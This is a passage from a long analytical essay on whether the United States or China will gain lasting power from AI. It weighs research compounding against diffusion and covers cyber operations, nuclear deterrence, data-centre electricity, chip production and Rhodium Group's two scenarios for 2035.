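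In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman replies that frontier models may be like cars that get faster every year, whose top speed matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. The best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage and some research, while most of the economy can manage with a much weaker one. He also expects each country to copy what the other discovers. AI could then spread everywhere while a lead at the frontier remained useful only in a few areas. Kahl makes the related point that a country that invents a new drug or missile still has to produce it.

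Furman's reply holds only while weaker models are good enough for factories. His exceptions also matter a great deal for bargaining. A government with much better espionage could learn how its rival ranks the disputes and how far it will concede. One with much better cyber weapons could threaten the power grids and factories that give its rival an advantage elsewhere.

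## How quickly an AI lead becomes economic and military power

An AI lead changes the terms of a bargain only once it raises a country's output or improves its prospects in a war. If that takes longer than the lead lasts, the rival will have equally good models by the time the gains arrive. American models are about half a year ahead, while steam power and electricity took decades to transform an economy.

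The case for a rising United States therefore depends on compounding. AI would automate first AI research and then production, and the country that started earlier would outgrow its rival by a widening margin. The opposing view, which emphasises diffusion, is that a new technology brings gains only after firms and armies have adopted it, trained people and reorganised their work, so the country that spreads it most widely wins, whoever invented it.

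### Compounding

For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. During the Industrial Revolution, the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to that period.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could do something similar on a much larger scale, without fighting anyone. Today an economy can turn part of its output into new machines, but not into new workers. Once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, it can also use its output to build more workers, which produce the output to build still more. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets bigger. Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

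He illustrates the idea with a formula in which output after t years is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size, but under this formula the larger one grows faster from the start. The table applies the formula to the United States and China alone, with the larger economy growing at 3 percent at first. The starting shares come from the two GDP measures given earlier.

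| Years from now | US share, starting from GDP at market rates | US share, starting from GDP at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

Compounding by itself favours the larger economy, which is a different country on each of the two measures. But an AI lead could let a smaller economy start this kind of growth first. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a comparable rise could take the American share from about 25 percent to about 70 percent.

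The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. If the United States stayed at 25 percent, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The leader would also have to do without some imports for a while. No country makes every product it needs, and chips are especially hard to make alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but he thinks a country whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept that for lasting dominance.

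Davidson is less sure about copying, since a follower can take apart technologies that the leader had to discover. He mentions that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph that made similar systems much easier to reproduce. He also expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because that is where most factories and workers are. American AI systems might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

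A reply on the LessWrong forum, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a rival could not place a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

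This is a good answer to espionage but a weaker one to distillation, which already happens and needs only the answers that a model gives to customers. A lab could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but then it couldn't sell access to them. Others could still copy robots and drugs once they were on sale.

A constant delay in copying, like a constant lag in AI, would matter more if growth became faster. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out as they speed up downhill. Suppose China adopts each advance five years after the United States. If both economies grow by 2 percent a year, the delay raises the ratio of US to Chinese output by 10 percent. If both grow by 20 percent a year, it multiplies that ratio by 2.5.

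### Diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for diffusion in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the technologies that matter most for national power are useful in nearly every industry, that their benefits take decades to arrive, and that those benefits go to the country with the widest base of people who can apply them.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, which many scholars treat as the most advanced industry of the time. But the United States, helped by its many ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its economy and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks Japan fell short because computing spread more widely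 in the United States.

Doshi uses the same overtaking of Britain as evidence that scale matters. The two explanations are compatible, but scale alone cannot explain why Russia, which was also very large, did not become the leading industrial economy. If Ding is right, China's size will help it only to the extent that Chinese firms learn to use AI well. In earlier work, Ding found that China was better at producing innovations than at spreading them.

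*AI's Economic Winners*, an adapted book chapter from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists practical obstacles that slow AI adoption, including the cost of training staff and changing how a firm works. Some firms also put off buying AI because it is changing quickly, so faster progress at the frontier could slow adoption for a time.

The main reply is that AI may be unusually easy to adopt. Aschenbrenner expected systems that could join a company much as a remote employee does, without the firm having to reorganise around them. That would speed up adoption more in offices than in factories, where someone still has to install the machines.

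### Research inside the labs

Compounding begins with AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence of this speedup grew much stronger in 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when the process could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. For that to happen, the help researchers get from better models has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as the easy ones run out.

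Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second term, s, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. The condition holds if s is above about 0.15, so a model one point better must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

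When r is 1, each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If models that score 4.5 points higher can double research effort by themselves, progress sustains itself, and if they can more than double it, progress accelerates.

To estimate s, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from early 2025 showed no clear productivity gain, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had raised their productivity fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement raises research effort by only about half, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would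 make the loop even weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues also think that s has been rising, and they do not rule out that it could soon pass the threshold.

Anthropic was similarly cautious later in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI, and describes the model as far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

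Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found more acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

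Both findings can be true. The 1.9 figure includes every cause of the acceleration, so the effect of AI alone is smaller. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase, for instance, then AI alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's result also rests partly on models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders comparing public models would miss some of the acceleration.

The evidence is hard to check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that Beijing and Washington have to judge the most important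 trend in this debate from a summary.

In METR's interviews, employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but their company's models were improving less than twice as fast. Some of the gap is surely exaggeration, but faster programming also can't speed up every part of research. Experiments need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs.

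They also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two steps that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, training overall becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step can never more than double overall efficiency. An American advantage gained this way would be real, but it would stop growing once the other step became the bottleneck. The Indian Express reports that METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

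Another factor in the rivalry with China is whether the new algorithms work as well for a country with fewer chips. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is compute. If the leader has 4 of each, its capability is 16. A rival with 1 unit of compute has a capability of 1 even if it copies the leader's algorithms, so copying doesn't help it. If capability were simply A × T, copying would give the rival 4. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have favoured such algorithms only because they expected more compute, in which case Chinese labs could look for methods that suit less compute.

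### Output outside the labs

A lab's AI progress can speed up without economic growth speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and most jobs don't allow this. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though narrow progress could eventually lead to broader gains.

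So far the economic effects look small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which only 7 percent used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it at all. Firms mentioned a lack of skills more often than any other barrier, as Ding's argument would predict.

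Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. Over the decade, Anthropic's estimate is more than 20 times Acemoglu's, though the two use somewhat different measures of productivity. Acemoglu was writing about much weaker models, and Anthropic was extrapolating from how its own customers used Claude.

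Even at the high estimate, AI would only roughly cancel the 1.7-point gap between the growth rates that the IMF expects for the two countries in 2027, and only if none of the gain reached China. That is very unlikely, because Chinese firms can already use models that are a few months old. For AI to make the United States grow faster than China, its economic effect would have to exceed both forecasts or remain mostly American.

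Surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other partly because they measure different things. SAS found that Chinese organisations were ahead in using generative AI, but American ones were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. Overall use was almost equal in McKinsey's survey, but CSIS reports that Chinese respondents were more likely to use generative AI only for work (25 percent against 15 percent), while North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and in their private lives (42 percent against 31 percent).

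None of these surveys measures how much people gain from using AI, which is what would change relative power. A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to rewrite emails or to redesign a production line. China leads in total use, which probably matters more for national output, and the United States leads in use per person, which matters more for productivity.

The Microsoft figures show that building the best models and using them are fairly separate achievements. The United States ranked only 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS adds that many American firms now use Chinese open-weight models, so some of the American adoption counted in surveys is also a success for Chinese developers. But Chinese firms have been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes it harder to spread AI through ordinary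 businesses. On current evidence, neither country has a clear lead in diffusion.

### Cyber operations

An AI lead may become military power fastest in cyber operations, because software does not have to be manufactured. A model that finds unknown software flaws can start doing so as soon as it is ready. According to The Indian Express, AI agents caused several prominent hacking incidents in 2026, which suggests that the danger is already real.

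A cyber capability may not stay exclusive for long, however. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By September, Anthropic was deploying Opus 5.5, which did at least as well as Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos, on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card. Anthropic limits what customers can do with Opus 5.5 and saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. This example concerns a single company, but if its general-use model could catch up within half a year, a Chinese model might do so soon afterwards.

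Fearon doubts that cyber operations would easily produce lasting military gains. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, he argues that disabling an enemy's communications works only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force. If both sides had similar capabilities, neither could be sure that its own systems were free of intruders. He thinks this uncertainty could even discourage attacks by making complicated operations riskier to start. A one-sided advantage would be more dangerous, because a state that could protect its own networks while shutting down its enemy's might do much better in a conventional war, at least at first. Fearon says he does not know if this is realistic.

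### Nuclear deterrence

His main argument in the chapter is that advanced AI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first, so invading such a state is extremely dangerous. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from an American invasion. The enormous American advantage in conventional forces has not even persuaded North Korea to stop building nuclear weapons.

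Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where strength and size usually win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one.

To escape this situation, a country with superior AI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly every weapon the rival launched. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together without a realistic test. AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success because there would be no data on such an attack. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random.

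A perfect defence would face similar problems. The rival could use missiles that change course, or build so many that they overwhelm the system. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the country beforehand. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

In the bargaining model, this means AI might change who would win a conventional war but would not make a war over vital interests much less damaging, so neither country would gain a good reason to attack. The American lead could still help in a dispute over something that China did not consider vital. The two governments might disagree about whether Taiwan is vital to China, and Fearon lists it among the places where both sides' interests make nuclear war more likely.

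Other writers think AI could defeat these countermeasures. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to locate nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to an article in Lawfare. It is unclear whether he is right, according to the version of the article published by the Institute for Law & AI, because nuclear arsenals may prove hard to disable even with AGI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises the possibility that superintelligence would yield a weapon that overwhelms all of an enemy's systems.

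Factories would still have to build the billions of drones, so such an attack would require a leap in production as well as in research. China is much better placed than the United States to mass-produce drones. A rival might also notice the effort in time to hide its weapons or build new ones. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers examine the same routes and also conclude that AI will probably not end deterrence.

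A better criticism of Fearon is that governments can act on mistaken beliefs about an AI lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and argues that the advantage of getting AGI first is so large that mutual deterrence breaks down, which pushes each side to release an unsafe system before the other does. This follows only if the first country could use its advantage before its rival reacted. Fearon denies that, but a government could believe it and act on it even if he is right.

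Fearon accepts part of this criticism. He thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, but worries that two governments might each fear an attack during an intense crisis. Measures that restore deterrence, such as hiding nuclear devices in another country's ports, could be dangerous too. If AI progressed very quickly, a rival might have to improvise these measures in months.

Fearon's position on conventional war is close to Ding's. An army with an idea for a better drone swarm still needs factories and training, and it must make many decisions about how to use the swarm. Fearon suspects that AI's greatest military effect may come from making one country's defence industry much more efficient than everyone else's, and that this would depend more on the country's society and government than on its AI. He also expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open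 ground. That would help Taiwan, provided its defenders got the equipment first. But China could benefit if it used AI to find and disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack.

### Evidence that would favour one mechanism

Compounding and diffusion predict different things over the next few years.

| Evidence | If compounding dominates | If diffusion dominates |
|---|---|---|
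| Gap between American and Chinese model scores | Widens year after year | Stays roughly constant |
| Research effort gained from each point of capability | Rises above 15 percent and stays there | Stays below it, or falls as other inputs run short |
| Economic growth | Rises fastest in the country with the best models | Rises fastest where firms use AI most effectively |
| Military strength | Depends mainly on access to the newest model | Depends mainly on production and training |

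The gap in model scores is the easiest of these to track, but it is better measured in points than in months. If American labs progressed 1.9 times as fast as before and Chinese labs kept the old pace, the gap in points would grow to 2.7 times its former size after a year. A Chinese lag of 6.5 months would grow to only about nine months, because the American labs would have needed less time to make the same gains.

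Epoch AI's index showed no such widening of the gap between open and closed models by May 2026. The larger gap in November is hard to interpret because the mix of tests had changed and American restrictions had tightened. If the gap on a fixed set of tests doubled while China's access to American technology stayed the same, that would be the best public evidence yet for compounding.

Economic evidence will take longer to appear and will be harder to interpret. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in March 2026 that American productivity had started to rise several years before generative AI could have had much effect, and that it would take years to know why. Faster American growth would not be enough to show that the AI lead had caused it. The evidence would be stronger if American industries using the newest models pulled ahead of similar Chinese industries using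 models six months older.

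## Whether factories and electricity can close the AI gap

China can use its economic output to build AI while the United States is still waiting for its AI lead to raise its own output. Data centres need electricity, cooling equipment, chips and raw materials, and an industrial economy can produce most of these. If China can convert its economic weight into computing power quickly, the US share of AI power would soon start to fall, as its share of economic power already had. The United States would then be the declining state in both.

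Turning electricity into trained AI models requires data centres, chips and memory. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips and too little of the memory they need. The United States has the chips but is running short of data centre space with enough power to run them.

### What parity would take

According to AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, the investment research firm Bernstein estimates that China has about 5 zettaFLOPS of AI computing power (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations a second) and the United States about 35. Bernstein thinks China could match the United States by 2035. If an electricity shortage held back American data centres, China could have more than three times as much compute as the United States by then.

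If the United States has R times as much compute as China, China can catch up in n years only if its annual growth factor is R^(1/n) times America's. With R at 7 and n at 9, that multiple is 1.24, so in a year when American compute doubles, Chinese compute has to grow to about two and a half times its size.

Estimates of China's existing AI computing power vary widely. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. If Bernstein counts the same way, China has the equivalent of about five million H100s. The Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two much lower estimates, 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from counting workloads. The workload estimate depends heavily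 on a guess that 20 percent of China's AI chips are working at any moment. The article's plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, which would give anything from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Basis | Extra Chinese growth needed each year for parity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low end of Kahl's range | 20% |
| 7 | Bernstein | 24% |
| 12.5 | ChinaTalk for China, Bernstein for the United States | 32% |
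| 16 | Institute for Progress, training compute | 36% |

Recent spending does not show China catching up at close to these rates. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 report by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, finds that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Even starting from the lower ratio of 7.5 to one that Heffernan gives for 2026, China would need about 90 years to catch up at the growth rates projected for that year.

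The Institute for Progress is more optimistic about China's compute, which it expects to grow by 91 percent to 8.8 million H100s in 2027. At that rate, China would stay on course for parity if American compute grew by less than 54 percent. But American-designed chips would make up most of China's compute, so Washington could slow this growth.

If Bernstein's parity date is right, the US share of the two countries' compute falls from 0.88 now to 0.79 in 2029, 0.66 in 2032 and 0.50 in 2035. With δ at 0.9, and assuming the share stays at 0.50 after that, this path is worth as much as a constant share of 0.66. On this path, the United States would be the declining state in AI from the start, and its best time to settle would be now.

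### Electricity

China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China is also expanding its grid. China Daily (2026) reports that State Grid, the main utility, invested a record 650 billion yuan in 2025, and contrasts this with American utilities, which must follow many different state and federal rules.

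The United States often has the power that data centres need but cannot deliver it in time. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, including some from China.

Interactive Brokers reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that spare power capacity fell from 26 to 19 percent in five years. Analysts usually regard 15 percent as critically tight, and eight of the 13 regional markets have already reached that level. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 GW short of power by 2028.

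A Bernstein report of March 2026 puts the cost of an AI data centre at $36 billion per gigawatt, or $6 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia processors. One gigawatt therefore holds about 6,000 racks, or 432,000 processors, so the 49 GW shortfall is equivalent to 21 million processors.

American firms can avoid some of this shortage by building abroad. Rhodium counts nearly 20 GW of projects announced in India alone since 2025, although many announced projects never get built. Chips abroad also add less to American power in a crisis, because the host government can decide who uses them.

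Cheap electricity has not yet given China an advantage in AI, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Bernstein expects Chinese firms to spend $147 billion on AI in 2027, less than Amazon's expected capital spending that year. According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*, Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, an average of $59 billion a year.

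### Paying for weaker chips with power

A chip that is a quarter as efficient as its rival needs four times as much electricity for the same work. Bernstein estimates that Chinese chips are at roughly that level today and thinks they could be more than half as efficient as their rivals by 2035. Rhodium compares two complete systems and finds that Huawei's uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

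Rhodium calculates that by 2030 China could supply enough electricity for 280 GW of data centres with American hardware, more than double the capacity Rhodium projects for the United States. Much of the supply would come from coal plants that now stand idle more than half the time. The table shows the equivalent American capacity if the same electricity powered weaker chips.

| Efficiency of Chinese chips compared with American | Electricity for the same work | American-style capacity that China could power |
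|---|---|---|
| 25%, Bernstein's figure for today | 4 times | 70 GW |
| 40%, Rhodium Group's comparison | 2.5 times | 112 GW |
| 50%, Bernstein's figure for 2035 | 2 times | 140 GW |
| 100% | the same | 280 GW |

China's lead in electricity is big enough to make up for chips that are 40 or 50 percent as efficient as American ones, but probably not for chips that are 25 percent as efficient.

Cost is less of an obstacle. A 1 GW data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $0.7 billion at eight cents each. China would need about four times as much electricity, but its industrial power is about 30 percent cheaper than American power, so the bill would be 2.8 times as large, or about $2 billion. The extra $1.3 billion a year is small next to the $36 billion that Bernstein estimates for building the centre. China would also need about four times as much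 cooling and electrical equipment, but its factories make both. Inefficient chips are therefore workable for a country with spare power. The United States already has the efficient chips that a country short of power needs.

Bernstein's scenario in which China has three times America's compute would need much more electricity from the Chinese grid. ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* reports a forecast by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that American data centres will reach nearly 200 GW by 2035, about half of it for AI. To match 100 GW with chips half as efficient, China would need 200 GW. Running constantly, that would use about a sixth of the electricity China generated in 2025. Three times as much compute would use about half. China could reach a threefold lead much more easily if American construction fell well short of the forecast.

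### Chips run out before electricity does

China's chip output is small compared with its power supply. Rhodium estimates that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027. Heim reckons that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. At that ratio, and at Bernstein's figure of 432,000 processors per gigawatt, the best case of 6 million chips would do the work of less than 5 GW of American data centres. Those chips would draw about 12 GW, or 4 percent of the electricity that Rhodium thinks China could provide by 2030. Using all of that electricity would take about 145 million Ascend 910Cs, or 24 years of production at the best-case rate for 2027.

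This estimate is rough, because newer chips will each do more work and use more power, but chip output would have to rise more than tenfold to use up the surplus electricity. Heffernan reaches a similar result by estimating that Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

The first limit on China's chip output is manufacturing. Huawei's chips come from SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, which cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It instead uses older machines that must expose the same layer several times, and each extra step adds errors. Heffernan cites an estimate from CNAS that 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's. At those rates, SMIC would have to process about 3.5 times as many wafers as TSMC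 to get the same number of working chips.

Larger chips have lower yields because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, doubling a chip's area squares its yield, so a yield of 50 percent drops to 25. For this reason, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that SMIC's newest process, N+3, worked for phone processors but would not be viable for data-centre chips. Heffernan reports, citing Epoch AI, that SMIC now uses N+3 for Huawei's latest Ascend chips, so the process seems usable, though perhaps with many chips discarded. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, put N+3's yield at about 20 percent and found that Chinese designers were crowding onto the older N+2 process instead.

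The tightest limit on China's production of AI chips is now high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 percent of the world's supply and America's Micron makes the rest, so the United States depends on an ally here too. Washington has banned sales of this memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output of AI compute could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

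The Chinese firm CXMT has begun making advanced high-bandwidth memory on a small scale, according to Heffernan. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to rise through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will matter more than the shortage of memory.

Making more chips does not guarantee that China will catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very aggressively by its own account, that Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power still falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. That would require Nvidia's total to grow more than twelvefold in two years, which seems a lot even with better chips, so the 2 percent may be too low.

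### A larger share of a smaller market

Forecasters expect Chinese AI chips to dominate the Chinese market. TrendForce forecasts a share of nearly 90 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. UBS expects 88 percent, but not until 2028, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Morgan Stanley expects 70 percent at the end of the decade.

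Chinese firms can supply a rising share of China's AI chips even as the shortage grows. World Journal, citing the research firm IDC, reports that Chinese firms made 41 percent of the roughly 4 million AI chips China received in 2025 and 64 percent of the roughly 2 million it received in the first half of 2026. Chinese production was growing about 55 percent a year, but the total was not growing. Chinese chips were replacing foreign ones, and because many of them are weaker, the computing power China added may have fallen.

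Bernstein's forecast that China will be self-sufficient in chips has a similar weakness. 莊 reports in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場* that Bernstein expects domestic supply to cover 39 percent of Chinese demand in 2026 and more than 100 percent in 2028, with sales growing by 74 percent a year. At that rate, supply in 2028 will equal 118 percent of 2026 demand, so China would be self-sufficient only if demand grew by less than 18 percent over the two years. If demand grew by 80 percent a year, the same rate as Chinese companies' capital spending, domestic supply would cover only about 36 percent of it in 2028.

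Individual Chinese chips may be improving faster than foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, rose by 24 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13 percent for other countries' chips. If overall performance improved at the same relative rate, better chips would provide a little under half of the 24 percent annual gain that parity requires, and the number of Chinese chips would still have to grow 13 percent a year faster than the American number. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, in which case nearly all the catching up would have to come from making more chips.

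### From compute to models

More compute would especially help Chinese labs develop the largest models. Rhodium reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the biggest American models used 800 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each word it processes. He said Chinese developers were stuck in the tens of billions because they lacked compute. He thought the gaps in talent and applications had the same cause, since a lab that can run only a few experiments attracts and trains fewer good researchers.

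Under the earlier rule of thumb, each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese compute adds about three and a quarter months to the American lead, so faster Chinese growth would close the gap slowly. If Chinese compute grew 24 percent a year faster than American compute, the ratio would halve every 3.2 years and the lead would shrink by about a month a year. The present lead of 6.5 months would disappear by about 2033, provided that distillation kept helping Chinese labs as much as it does now.

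Better methods could narrow the gap faster than adding compute. Moonshot reportedly made the training of Kimi K3 about 25 percent more efficient with one change to the model's design. By the same rule, that is worth about a month, as much as a year of catching up in compute. American labs can copy such a change once they know about it, so the gain may not last.

### Two futures for 2035

In its report, Rhodium compares China with the "G7+", which it defines as the G7, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. It scores both sides from 0 to 4 on eight layers of technology, mostly by market share.

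| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | One of the figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | Power for 280 GW of data centres by 2030 |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC's most advanced capacity is over 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | Ten times as much American as Chinese spending in 2025 |
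| AI models | Parity | Chinese models had 41% of downloads on the Hugging Face platform in 2025 |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | China matches the G7+ in sales of mobile network equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | 47% of the world's smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | No Chinese online software vendor earns over $1 billion a year |

The verdict on models reflects use as well as quality, since Rhodium accepts that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. Market shares are also a poor measure of how much damage a missing input can do. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, a minor metal used in fibre-optic cable, which AI data centres need in enormous amounts. China's industrial strength can therefore slow American AI as well as speed up Chinese AI. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years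 to open, so this leverage should last into the 2030s.

Rhodium describes two extreme outcomes for 2035 and stresses that neither is a prediction. In one, called "Winning", the United States and its partners pool their markets, agree on security standards that keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks, and raise tariffs together if China cuts off materials. They reform their grids, and their lead in total compute keeps growing. China still has spare electricity, but its inefficient chips sell poorly in countries where power is scarce.

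In "Game Over", Washington relies on its lead in models and falls out with its partners, while slow permits limit the US electricity supply. China uses threats over raw materials to get export controls relaxed and eventually builds its own equivalent of the most advanced chipmaking machines. It sells cheap networks, robots and AI services to much of the world, and data from its factories improves its industrial AI.

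The two outcomes differ mostly in how well the allies cooperate, which is hard to forecast. A government that expected "Game Over" should settle while its chips are still scarce and valuable, but one that could bring about "Winning" should wait, because it would bargain with China from a stronger position in 2035.

### Whether AI could rebuild American factories

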